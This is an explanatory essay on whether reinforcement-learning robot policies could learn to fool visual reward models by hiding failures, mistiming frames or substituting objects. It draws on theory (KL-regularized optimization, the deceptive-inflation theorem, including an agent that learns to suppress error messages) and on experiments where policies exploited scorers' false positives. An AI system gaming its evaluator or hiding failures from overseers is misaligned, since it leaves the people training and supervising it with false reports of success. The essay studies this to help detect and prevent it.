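# Could reinforcement learning policies discover sleight of hand against visual reward models?

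## What a visual reward model sees, and what would count as sleight of hand

A visual reward model is a program that scores a robot's attempt at a task from camera images and a written description of the task. Engineers use the scores to train the robot, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common and low-scoring behaviour disappears. This works as long as high scores correspond to finished tasks. But a behaviour that only looks successful from the camera's position gets the same score as a real success. Conjurers rely on the same gap between what happened and what an observer could tell. Whether training could lead a robot to similar tricks depends first on what information the reward model receives.

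### Learning from a score

A robot arm might be given the instruction "put the cup in the drawer". A policy, which is a rule with many adjustable numbers, controls the arm by turning the current camera images into the next movement. Each complete attempt is called a rollout and gets a score, the reward. In one early rollout the gripper misses the cup, in another it lifts the cup and drops it beside the drawer, and occasionally the cup goes in. After a batch of rollouts, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's numbers to make the movements in the better-scoring attempts more likely, and the arm tries again.

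This loop is reinforcement learning. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) states the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many robot experiments simplify this to one score at the end of each rollout.

The cup and the drawer affect training only through the score. If the reward model gives full marks for a cup that has slipped down behind the drawer, training reinforces that outcome as readily as the correct one. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore treats the quality of the reward model as an upper bound on how far training can improve a robot. A single training run in the robot experiments in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes 5,040 rollouts, which gives the policy many chances to make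 a mistake that happens to score well.

### From hand-written rewards to video models

In a simulator, the score for the cup can be a line or two of code, because the program holds the position of every object. Such a score is a ground-truth reward, meaning that it comes from the real state of the world. In a real kitchen, no program holds those positions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that the quantities that matter there are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable. An engineer can add sensors and write a formula for one task, typically a distance to the target plus a success condition (the bowl rests on the plate, the gripper is open). Each new task needs another formula, and this added work is the main complaint of Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*.

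People can score attempts well instead. Lee and colleagues had a person reward a real robot arm each time it succeeded in pulling out a drawer, and its success rate rose from 10% to 90%. Training took 6,000 control steps, with at most 70 per attempt, so someone had to judge at least 86 attempts for one simple skill. People also make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the 2017 case of a simulated gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that raters thought it was grasping the object.

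Vision-language models, which take both images and text, offered a cheaper way to score behavior. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP, a model that turns a picture and a sentence each into a list of numbers, and gave a higher reward the better the two lists aligned. A simulated humanoid learned to kneel from just the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling", though only with the largest CLIP model available. In preliminary runs, smaller versions produced what looked like reward hacking, meaning a high score gained without doing what the score was meant to measure, but this disappeared with the bigger models. Lindner and colleagues were somewhat surprised to see so little of it, and left open how the method would hold up under stronger optimization.

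Meanwhile, other groups were fine-tuning vision-language models to classify a task as complete or incomplete. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes how this work moved on to estimating progress during the task. RoboReward and Robometer came out of that shift, and both learned from large collections of robot video.

Such collections mostly show robots succeeding, so Lee and colleagues made failed examples from successful ones. They paired a video with an instruction it did not satisfy, or cut the video short before the task was done. They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 45,072 scored examples. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected over a million rollouts from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures, and also trained their model to pick the better of two attempts. On a real arm, Robometer's output then provided all the scores and determined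 when each attempt ended, while people only reset the scene. The success rate on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. So these scorers are useful, and the case for worrying about them is based on how people already use them.

### What goes in and what comes out

Tian and colleagues define a reward model in general form as a function that maps a sequence of observations and a task description to a sequence of scores. For a tabletop arm, each observation typically holds one image from a third-person camera and one from a camera on the wrist. The model has no view of the far side of the cup or the inside of a closed drawer unless one of the images shows it.

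In practice, the model often gets less input than that. Robometer uses eight frames, always including the first and the current one. If they are spread evenly over a thirty-second attempt, they are more than four seconds apart. Most of its training footage comes from external cameras, at 240 pixels along the shorter side. It learns to estimate progress largely from elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of T frames, the training target for frame t is t/T. Training also includes rewound clips and mismatched instructions, which teach it that later frames don't always show more progress.

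RoboReward grades the end of the rollout from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (the final state meets every requirement). On 2,831 human-checked test examples, the larger version was off by 0.665 of a grade on average. The model in *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) writes out what changed since the last step before it gives a number. By contrast, *RoboJev* (2026) describes a judge that returns only a verdict.

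| Scorer | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP reward (Lindner and colleagues) | one image, one sentence | a similarity score |
| RoboReward (Lee and colleagues) | video of the rollout, instruction | a grade from 1 to 5 |
| Robometer (Liang and colleagues) | eight frames, instruction | progress from 0 to 1 and a success probability, for each frame |
| SOLE-R1 (Schroeder and colleagues) | goal, first frame, recent frames, its own last estimate | written reasoning and progress from −100 to 100 |
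| *RoboJev* | the rollout | success or failure |

None of these outputs has a value for "the picture does not show it". In their survey, Liang and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of real robots by whether each camera view held enough evidence to judge the task, and more than a third of the single views did not. They then tested 27 evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and none of the interfaces they tested could report insufficient evidence. When a view held no evidence about the task, most of the evaluators that compared pairs of images still reported progress. Adding cameras helped the models that had a separate input for each camera, but did not help a model that received the views tiled into a single picture.

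For a policy in training, this means that an unseen outcome still gets a number, and the number may be a good one.

### Three tests for sleight of hand

An overseer is whoever judges the rollout, whether a person or a visual reward model, and a false positive is a failed rollout that the overseer scores as a success. Sleight of hand, as a working definition, is behaviour that earns a false positive by exploiting what the overseer cannot see, misses or loses track of. A learned behaviour deserves the name if it meets three conditions:

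1. The task failed by ground truth. Someone opens the drawer, or reads the simulator's coordinates, and the cup is not there.
2. The overseer scored the rollout as a success, working from a camera, a record and a scoring program that the robot had left alone.
3. The behaviour stops paying when someone changes the camera, the timing of the frames or the question.

The cup behind the drawer illustrates the changed-view condition, since a second camera at the back of the cabinet would remove the reward. If the cup falls out between two sampled frames and the last frame shows only a closed drawer, sampling frames more often would also remove it. If the drawer holds a different cup, asking "is this the cup that stood on the table at the start?" may get a different answer from asking "is there a cup in the drawer?"

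When training makes a false positive common, it counts as reward hacking, whatever its cause. Schroeder and colleagues looked for reward hacking across 40 tasks by comparing "perceived success", the progress their scorers reported, with the robots' true success. Where both were low, the score had been too weak to learn from. Where perceived success was high but true success was low, the policy had hacked the reward, and this was the main way training failed with GPT-5 and Gemini as scorers. The comparison cannot show which weakness a policy exploited. When they reviewed individual rollouts, they found brief events that the scorer missed, views that left an object's state unclear, and moderate scores for objects that were merely close to the goal or lined up with it. A policy could exploit the first two for sleight of hand, but the third might only be poor judgement by the scorer.

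A reward model's plain error can look very similar to sleight of hand. Lee and colleagues describe a rollout in which a robot was instructed to pull a drawer out, but the gripper collapsed to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained for reasoning about robots, gave the rollout 5 out of 5. When prompted to describe the video, it generated a description of fingers closing around the handle and dragging the box along. Lee and colleagues count this among the mistakes that people catch easily. The robot had not hidden anything from the camera, so a different camera would probably not have helped, although nobody tried one.

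A second rollout from the same experiments is harder to classify. The instruction was to put a toy monkey on a towel. At the end, the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel, but the model again gave the maximum score. The paper calls the hovering obvious in one passage and the final frame ambiguous in another. A low side camera would have shown whether the monkey was resting on the towel. One misjudged rollout is not yet a learned behaviour, but hovering would become a candidate for sleight of hand if training on that score made it more frequent and adding the side camera's view then removed the reward.

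Reward tampering is a different way to get a high score, in which the policy alters the sensor, the record or the scoring process. For example, a robot arm might knock the camera round to face a wall, or a software agent might edit the file of scores. The changed-view condition cannot separate tampering from sleight of hand, because a second camera would expose the knocked camera too. The requirement that the robot leave the equipment alone does separate them. Under that requirement, a gripper that turns the lens is tampering, while one that moves in front of it is only hiding something. The distinction matters in practice because bolting down the camera and locking the log file prevent tampering but don't help with the cup behind the drawer.

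The boundary is less sharp for patterns of pixels that merely confuse a network. Suppose a glint on the gripper raises the score while the cup stands in full view on the table. Moving the camera would remove both the glint and the reward, so the behaviour seems to qualify as sleight of hand. Changing the scene's appearance but not its events should help tell the two apart. A pixel pattern should stop working under a slightly different light or tabletop texture, whereas a trick that depends on where the cup is, when it moved or which cup it is should still work. This criterion is an inference from the definition, and there will be mixed cases.

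The drawer experiment of Luo and colleagues shows how the conditions apply to measured behaviour. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of three, but some rollouts opened the upper one. This is a wrong-object failure, in which the policy performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. The simulator's joint positions showed that these rollouts had failed, but Robometer gave them a mean score of 0.61, against 0.64 for real successes and 0.32 for all rollouts. Luo and colleagues then rendered the frames again with every unnamed object back in its starting place, and the mean score for wrong-object failures fell to 0.19. Training on the new frames no longer made these failures more common than training on ground truth did.

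That clearly meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third on a generous reading, because the experimenters edited the scene in the picture and did not move the camera. Changing the instruction to name the upper drawer did not help, as Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts that had opened the middle one.

### Why intent does not come into it

A policy can learn sleight of hand without intending to deceive. Suppose a gripper happens to pass in front of the lens at the right moment, and the rollout gets a high score. The algorithm makes the movements in that rollout slightly more likely, and after thousands of attempts the chance movement can become a habit. Moths came to look like bark in much the same way, because birds ate the ones that stood out. Luo and colleagues explain their whole result through scores, without appealing to a goal of misleading anyone. In their account,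 an outcome becomes more frequent when it outscores the rollouts it competes with.

The claim that a policy hides a failure *in order to* mislead is much stronger, and a false positive alone does not support it. It would take evidence that the policy contains information about what the observer can see and acts on it. One sign would be a trained policy that, with no further training, hides the cup from a camera in a new position on the first attempt, or does the task properly once the camera is off. But a policy trained under many camera positions could also behave this way if it had learned a separate habit for each. Better evidence would be an internal representation of the camera's view that researchers could alter to change where the cup ends up.

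Conjuring suggests four kinds of visual deception that could meet the three conditions. A policy could hide the failure from the camera, as with the cup behind the drawer. It could time the revealing movement to fall between two frames, or at a moment when an observer tends to miss a visible change. It could use substitution, putting the wrong cup in the drawer and letting it pass for the right one. Finally, it could use what conjurers call misdirection, where everything happens in plain view while something else steers the observer's attention, memory or reasoning away from how the effect comes about.

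## Three views of what training will find

Hardly anyone has used the term "sleight of hand" when debating whether training would find such tricks. The three views below are assembled from arguments in papers on related questions, most of them about language models or human raters. None of the authors holds any of these views in full, and applying their results to robots and cameras is mostly inference. The first view is that training finds anything that looks like success, including tricks. The second is that it finds only crude errors, because a proper sleight of hand is too unlikely to turn up by chance. The third is that tricks may turn up for a while, but better overseers will stop them.

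### Anything that looks like success

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) analyses what happens when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible policy then puts all its probability on the output with the highest score, or shares it among any that tie for it, however rare they were at the start. In the example of the cup and the drawer, a hidden failure that scores 0.71 would displace every honest rollout that scores 0.70.

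Engineers often do hold training back. A common method is to subtract a penalty for leaving the starting policy, so that training maximises

average score − β × distance from the starting policy.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new policy's rollouts. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began, even when moving further away would raise the score.

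The best policy under this objective has a simple form. At the optimum, no small shift of probability from one rollout to another can improve the total. That requires score − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) to come to the same value for every rollout, and rearranging gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score/β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum of all the products makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior belief and the score as the evidence that revises it.

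Suppose a robot's starting policy puts the cup in the drawer in 20% of rollouts, only appears to do so in another 10%, and plainly fails in the remaining 70%. The overseer gives a reward of 0.7 for both real and apparent success and 0.2 for plain failure. The calculation below uses 1/β = 3.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(3 × score) | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 20% | 0.7 | 8.17 | 1.63 | 44% |
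| Apparent success | 10% | 0.7 | 8.17 | 0.82 | 22% |
| Plain failure | 70% | 0.2 | 1.82 | 1.28 | 34% |

Real and apparent success both more than double. The overseer would report that the success rate rose from 30% to 66%, but a third of those successes would be false, as before training. The formula multiplies real and false successes by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2 to 1 whatever the strength of the penalty.

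A small difference in score changes this a lot. If apparent success scored 0.8, it would make up 27% of rollouts at 1/β = 3, compared with 41% for real success. The two would be equally common when 1/β reached about 7, and apparent success would make up 79% of rollouts at 20. Real success would rise to a peak of about 48% before falling to 21%. The policy would therefore improve early in training but get worse if the engineer continued.

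Luo and colleagues applied the same formula to robot arms, where it correctly predicted, before training, which of three stacking set-ups would go wrong. They distinguish between strong and weak penalties. While the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average of the rollouts it competes with, which is 0.35 in the example. Once the penalty is weak, the highest individual scores matter most, so a kind of failure with a mediocre average can still take over if a few of its rollouts score near the top.

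Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a trick can score as well as the real thing because an evaluator compresses many features of a behaviour into one number. Very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can therefore get the same score. In their view, strong optimization then pushes a policy towards whichever behaviour gets that score more easily. In the formula, the easier behaviour would be the one with the higher starting probability. If an untrained arm drops cups behind the drawer more often than into it, the hidden failure starts out more likely than success and remains so after training.

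The strongest support for this view is a theorem about human raters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on human comparisons when the raters see only part of what happened. In its model, a rater looks at the visible record of each of two attempts, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events behind it. The rater is more likely to prefer the attempt with the higher expected value under that belief. A learning algorithm that assumes the rater saw everything will then maximise how good the attempts look.

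An attempt's overestimation error is how much its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if its average overestimation error is larger and it looks better to the rater. This definition doesn't require the policy to intend anything. Lang and colleagues also define *overjustification*, in which the rater underestimates a policy less than it underestimates the reference policy, but the policy's true value is lower. For example, a robot arm might hold every cup up to the camera before putting it away, and so put away fewer cups.

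The theorem compares a policy that is best by appearance but not in truth with one that is best in truth but not by appearance. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This holds under four conditions:

- The same state of the world always produces the same observation.
- The raters judge by expected value under their beliefs, with the usual random variation in their choices.
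- They supply an unlimited number of comparisons.
- The learning algorithm takes no account of what they could not see.

Deceptive inflation on its own is therefore not guaranteed, and the theorem does not apply if the policy that looks best is also the best.

In one of the examples, what the agent learns depends heavily on whether the rater suspects it of hiding errors. A software agent has to install two packages and can suppress the error messages from the second installation. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater thinks that the agent either never tried to install it or hid a failed attempt. A rater who considers hiding unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, and training on those preferences teaches the agent to hide errors. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated feedback, the agents switched between hiding errors and installing openly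 exactly where the researchers had calculated they would.

The cup behind the drawer is a similar case, except that perfect concealment can only tie with success. If the camera shows the same closed drawer whether the cup is inside or behind it, and the earlier frames also match, an overseer that sees only those frames has to give both rollouts the same score. Under the formula, tied rollouts stay in the same ratio, so the trick never takes over. To crowd out real success, a trick has to look *better* than it, for instance because cups that do go into the drawer tend to leave a handle sticking out. This is an inference from combining the two results, and it separates the view into two claims. The first, that training will multiply high-scoring false positives that the starting policy already produces, is hard to dispute. The second and stronger claim, that tricks come to dominate, also requires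 tricks to score higher than real success.

The theorem also describes a fully optimized policy, and a training run of ordinary length might not produce one. It assumes, too, that the agent sees the full state of the world, while a robot policy may see little more than its overseer does. The policies that Schroeder and colleagues trained received only two camera streams and readings of the arm's own position.

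### Only crude errors

The case for the second view is inferred from a formula by Korbak and colleagues, who do not make this case themselves. An elaborate trick might have four movements: the arm lifts the cup, passes the gripper in front of the lens, lets the cup slip behind the cabinet at that moment, and closes the drawer. If each movement happened by chance in one out of 32 rollouts, independently of the others, the whole sequence would occur about once in a million rollouts.

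If the trick scores 0.7, the same as a real success, the formula multiplies its probability by 2.2, as it does for everything else with that score, and the trick ends up at about two in a million. Weakening the penalty can raise this to at most 3.3 in a million, because real and apparent success together start at 30%, and once they approach 100%, nothing with the same score can grow any further. The next table shows how the result changes for the same starting policy if the trick scores a full 1.0.

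| 1/β | Share of a trick that scores 0.7 | Share of a trick that scores 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 2.2 in a million | 5.4 in a million |
| 10 | 3.3 in a million | 66 in a million |
| 20 | 3.3 in a million | 0.13% |
| 40 | 3.3 in a million | 35% |
| 50 | 3.3 in a million | 92% |

Even the results in the right-hand column may never occur in practice. The table gives the best policy in theory, but a training algorithm learns only from the rollouts it samples. With the 5,040 rollouts that Luo and colleagues used and the trick at its starting frequency, only about one training run in 200 would contain it even once. In the other runs, the algorithm would have no example of it to reinforce.

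Crude errors are easier to find, because a random policy triggers them all the time. Most of the false successes that Schroeder and colleagues' policies found, starting from random movements, were crude errors in which scorers mistook a blocked view for a lifted object, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. Such errors need one coincidence, while the four-movement trick needs several in the right order. The line between crude errors and sleight of hand shouldn't be drawn too sharply, though, since blocking the view is the simplest way of hiding something.

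Conjurers also have the advantage of planning their tricks. They work out what people can see from their seats and what they expect to happen next, then design a method around it. The policy in the drawer experiment is a network of about 250 million parameters that turns current observations into a short series of movements. Nothing suggests that it contains a model of its overseer. A policy this simple could find a trick only by accident.

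There are several replies to this view, and they have different strengths.

Partial versions of the trick may already raise the score. Each of the four movements occurs in about 157 of 5,040 rollouts. If closing the drawer raises the score from 0.2 to 0.4 even when the cup is elsewhere, training will soon make it routine, and the chance of the other three movements occurring together is then about one in 33,000. If passing in front of the lens also raises the score, the chance improves to about one in a thousand. Partial credit affects whether training ever reaches the formula's optimum, but it doesn't change the optimum itself, in which each complete rollout counts with its own score.

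Schroeder and colleagues have some related evidence from honest skills. They steered an already trained robot policy through a long task in a cluttered scene. The policy learned nothing from a reward given only for finishing the task, but their progress scores raised its success rate from 2% to a median of 12%. A difficult trick should be learnable step by step in the same way, if the overseer gives credit for the steps. Luo and colleagues add a reason to distrust the figure of two in a million. They treat the formula as a first approximation when training adjusts the whole network, because such training also produces behaviour that the starting policy did not have.

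A weaker penalty amplifies more, as the right-hand column shows. At 1/β = 20, a trick that scores 1.0 would already turn up about seven times in 5,040 rollouts. Where there is no explicit penalty, the length of training plays that role. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats stopping early as an implicit penalty and finds that an explicit one often changes little by comparison. It cites a result by Gao and colleagues in which explicit penalties gained more of the learned reward for the same distance from the starting policy, but no more of the true reward. It also calls results that hold in the limit, like that of Korbak and colleagues, only suggestive of what happens in practice, and the same caution should apply to both tables above. In the drawer experiment, gentler optimization only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures. This reply does not apply to a trick that only ties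 with success.

The starting policy may also be far from random. Engineers now often begin with a policy trained on demonstrations, which performs whole actions competently, including the wrong ones. The drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in 14% of rollouts before it had received any reward. For that kind of failure, "one in a million" is wrong by five orders of magnitude. If a policy was trained on videos of people, those videos might likewise include hands covering objects, or things going into one container and coming out of another. But it is just as possible that demonstrations make tricks rarer, since they mostly show robots doing what they should. Whether they make hiding and timing more or less common is an open empirical question.

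Finally, a policy might learn to model its overseer. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that training language models on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach them a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. These models, however, can reason in words about how someone will grade them. A robot policy built on a large vision-language model might inherit some of that ability, but this is speculation.

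Given these replies, the second view is still convincing for tricks that need precise timing and several steps. It is much less convincing for anything a clumsy or half-trained policy does by accident, such as hiding an object by standing in front of it or picking up the wrong cup.

### A temporary problem

On the third view, all this depends on overseers that will soon be out of date. The apparent reward hacking in Lindner and colleagues' early runs went away with a bigger model, and Schroeder and colleagues' purpose-built reward model was much harder to fool than GPT-5 or Gemini. Policies hacked that reward model more often when its training data excluded either genuine failed attempts or general exercises in spatial reasoning and comparing frames, and engineers can supply more of both.

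The formula gives this view some support. Suppose a better overseer reduces apparent success from 10% of the starting rollouts to 1%, with 20% real success and 79% plain failure. If apparent and real success both still score 0.7, apparent success can never exceed one rollout in 21, however weak the penalty, so a smaller blind spot does mean a smaller problem. But if the remaining 1% scores 0.9, it becomes as common as real success when 1/β reaches about 15. Training could therefore still favor a few failures that the overseer overrates, even if the overseer has improved greatly on average.

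So the worst case matters at least as much as the average, and on simple visual questions models' worst-case accuracy is still noticeably below their average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough. When they had to be right on every repeat and every variant, their average fell to 85.8%, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%.

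According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the errors, and miscounted objects made up 23%. An overseer tracking a cup also has to know where it is and which way it went.

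Training in effect makes a policy search for the cases its overseer gets wrong, because it makes behavior that scored too well more frequent. An overseer that judges 97% of an ordinary mixture of rollouts correctly may, after training, face a mixture with many more of the kinds it misjudges.

However, Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt for the exam only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so the results are weak evidence of how often models misread everyday scenes. This matters less here because training selects for failures in a similar way. A bigger limitation is that the prompts are single questions about text or still images, and answering them is a different task from scoring a video of a robot.

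Inconsistency is not always exploitable either. If an overseer misjudges every kind of failure equally often and at random, all failures gain the same reward on average, so training does not favour one over another. A policy can learn to use an error only if the error depends on something the policy does, such as where it leaves the cup. The gap between 97% and 85.8% could contain both kinds of error. Measuring how much of it a robot could exploit would take a different experiment, in which a policy trains against the model and someone checks the results against ground truth.

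Schroeder and colleagues, who ran experiments of that type, warn that policies can still exploit their reward model's errors in unfamiliar situations, and that a robot needs separate safety measures. The third view therefore seems right that overseers are improving, but it offers less reason to think the remaining errors will be harmless. A robot trained this year also can't benefit during training from improvements made later.

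### Where the views part

The tricks a policy finds will depend largely on whether visual reward models share human limits. Magicians developed their methods on people, who attend to one thing at a time and fill in what they did not see. If reward models make the same mistakes, stage magic already provides a list of what to look for in training. If they make different mistakes, a policy is more likely to find tricks that would look absurd to a person, and someone who watched a sample of the videos would catch many of them.

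Benchmarks so far show that models have visual limits that people don't, but not whether models also fail where people do. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in current models using 2,876 short-answer questions that are easy for people, in seven categories ranging from reading text in images to visual tracking. Neither it nor Humanity's First Exam can reveal shared failures, because both use questions that people find easy. Testing for shared failures requires giving people and models the same scenes that are known to fool people.

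The first two views disagree largely over partial credit. Robometer and RoboReward are both built to reward attempts that get part of the way, and even Schroeder and colleagues' own model gave moderate scores to some near misses. This doesn't show whether half a *trick* also scores higher than a plain failure. A cup that has slid halfway behind the cabinet might look like progress or like a mess. Engineers could find out without training anything, by staging half-finished tricks and scoring the videos with the reward model. If the scores rose step by step towards the full trick, the argument from rare behaviour would be much weaker. A reward model that returns only success or failure would give no credit for these steps, but it would also remove the guidance that a robot needs to learn a hard task.

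The third view depends on whether a fix still works after a policy has trained against it. A corrected reward model may score all the old tricks properly but have new weak points that only further optimization exposes. Wang and colleagues expect this to be common, arguing that a policy and evaluator that adapt to each other over several rounds often end up with shared blind spots. The re-rendering repair by Luo and colleagues, however, held up in new training runs on both of their tasks. Each run started from the initial policy and lasted 40 rounds of updates, so the results are good evidence that the repair survives one course of training. A harder test would continue training the resulting policy against the repaired reward for several times as long.

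## Policies on record that fooled or altered their evaluators

The best evidence on robots that fooled a visual reward model comes from Schroeder and colleagues, who trained the same policies against several scorers and checked the results against ground truth. Smaller pieces of evidence come from a nut-assembly task, video games, image generators and models that answer questions about pictures. Bad work scored highly in all of these cases, but the policy much less often benefited from something its overseer couldn't see or failed to notice.

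### Forty tasks with no reward but the model's score

Schroeder and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model alone could teach a robot a skill, using 40 tasks such as opening a window, pressing the button on a coffee machine and picking up a can. Six tasks ran on real arms and the rest in four simulators. Every policy began with random movements and had no demonstrations. After each attempt, the reward model estimated progress frame by frame, and these estimates were the only reward.

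The researchers recorded true success separately, using the simulator's own signals in simulation and physical criteria on the real arms, such as a tape mark that the drawer had to reach. The criteria were lenient, since an attempt counted as a success if it met the goal at any moment, even if the robot then dropped the object.

Policies that learned from SOLE-R1's scores succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks when GPT-5 was the scorer and 5 when Gemini was. Policies that learned from Robometer or RoboReward had almost no success outside one simulator.

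Schroeder and colleagues plotted each task's perceived success against its true success. Both measures average the highest value from each attempt. Most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were reward hacking, while SOLE-R1's failures were mostly low on both measures. Its policies hovered near an object or repeatedly tapped a handle, and it kept giving them low scores. Because perceived success uses the highest estimate, one overrated moment in each attempt is enough to make a failed task look like a success.

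The reward hacking cases meet the first two conditions for sleight of hand. The arm failed the task by ground truth, and the rollout was scored a success using an external camera that the arm neither carried nor altered. Whether these cases meet the third condition is unknown, because the researchers did not rescore the rollouts from a different camera.

The comparison between scorers was also uneven. SOLE-R1 received both the wrist and external camera views, and the first frame of the attempt alongside the recent ones. GPT-5 and Gemini received only the external view, at the current and previous steps. On the real arms, they scored 10 frames of each 20-step attempt, while SOLE-R1 scored all 20. Some of SOLE-R1's resistance to hacking could therefore come from receiving more visual information.

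Schroeder and colleagues made this choice because, on ten simple tasks, the robots learned less well when GPT-5 and Gemini were given the wrist view, both views together, or a longer history. On the real arms, the general models' output sometimes described several robots when they were given a composite of two views. But these trials measured only how well the robots learned, so a second view might still make GPT-5 harder to fool, even if robots learn less well from its feedback.

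### What the hand review found

Schroeder and colleagues then reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure to one main type of error.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state unclear in an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for appearances that go with success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
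| Hallucinated success | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

These percentages are shares of each model's errors, so the 42% for GPT-5 is not a share of all its attempts. The paper doesn't give the number of rollouts per model, and they don't appear to be split equally, since 25 for each of the four models would give percentages in multiples of 4. Small differences between columns therefore deserve little weight, but the gap between 9% and 35–42% is large enough to take seriously.

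SOLE-R1's errors in the first two rows, which concern brief events and incomplete views, mostly worked against the policy, although these seem like the errors sleight of hand would exploit. When SOLE-R1 missed the moment a latch released, its progress estimate stayed flat even though the robot had made real progress. When it couldn't tell whether the gripper held an object, it tended to give a low score. If a scorer treats what it can't see as failure, a policy gains nothing from the scorer's blind spots.

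Hallucinated success is the error category that leads to reward hacking, and it seems to mix two kinds of error. Schroeder and colleagues define it as inferring success when the observations contradict it, and their examples include the blocked view and the nearby gripper. But a blocked view contains no evidence either way, and a policy that learned to block the view would be hiding its failure. The nearby gripper could also be a viewpoint problem if the camera couldn't show the gap between the fingers and the object. If the gap was clearly visible, the scorer misjudged what was in the image.

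So probably only some of the 42% is sleight of hand, and we can't tell how much from the table. The shares of hallucinated success were similar for the Gemini models and GPT-5, even though only the Gemini prompt asked for caution, telling the models to avoid overestimating when unsure. This is only weak evidence about the prompt's effect, since the models also differ in other ways.

The percentages in the table are for scorers from 2025, and there is no good reason to assume they apply to current ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the strongest models. Liang and colleagues tested newer models, but on recorded videos, and the error rate on a fixed set is weak evidence of how often a policy in training would fool them.

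### Why false positives do the damage

In a smaller experiment, reported in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on Assemble-Nut, a task that involves picking up a nut and fitting it over a peg. An off-the-shelf vision-language model classified each attempt as a success or failure. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

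The scorer reported success too early, often when the robot had only picked up the nut, and the policy learned to collect that reward. This meets the first two conditions, but it is a doubtful case of sleight of hand. Gumbsch and colleagues fixed the scorer by rewriting its instruction using a few demonstrations, after which its outputs on their example videos matched the ground truth. Since the cameras and frames had not changed, the model could apparently already detect where the nut was and had been applying too loose a standard of "assembled".

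This case exposes a weakness in the third condition, which allows the reward to be removed by changing the question. A new question can direct the scorer to something it missed, such as which cup is in the drawer, or it can just define success more exactly, as here. Only the first should count as evidence of sleight of hand, because in the second the original error was a misunderstanding of the task.

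When Gumbsch and colleagues searched for a better instruction, they weighted the rate of correctly rejected failures 100 times as heavily as the rate of correctly accepted successes, because they reasoned that accepting a failure (a false positive) harms learning more than rejecting a success (a false negative). With this weighting, a scorer that rejects everything would do almost perfectly, so they had to restart the search several times to avoid that outcome.

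Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argue for this claim with a theorem and several experiments. They consider a game in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor γ, a position s that is T steps from the goal has a true value V\*(s) = γᵀ under perfect play. A vision model that rewards the agent for each completed instruction in effect supplies an estimate, h(s), of V\*(s), because every completed instruction makes the goal seem closer.

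Suppose γ is 0.99 and the model wrongly registers that the agent has picked up a key. The goal then appears to be 10 steps away, so the position appears to be worth 0.90. The agent actually has to go back for the key, so the goal is 40 steps away and the position is worth only 0.67. A false negative makes the estimate too low.

The theorem divides the gap between what a perfect player would earn and what the learned policy earns into regret, which comes from imperfect learning, and bias, which comes from errors in h. If h never exceeds V\*, the bias has an upper limit. False negatives only lower h, so the limit still holds. A single false positive can push h above V\* somewhere, and then the limit no longer applies. Losing this guarantee does not necessarily make the policy worse, and the theorem does not show that any particular false positive does more damage than any particular false negative.

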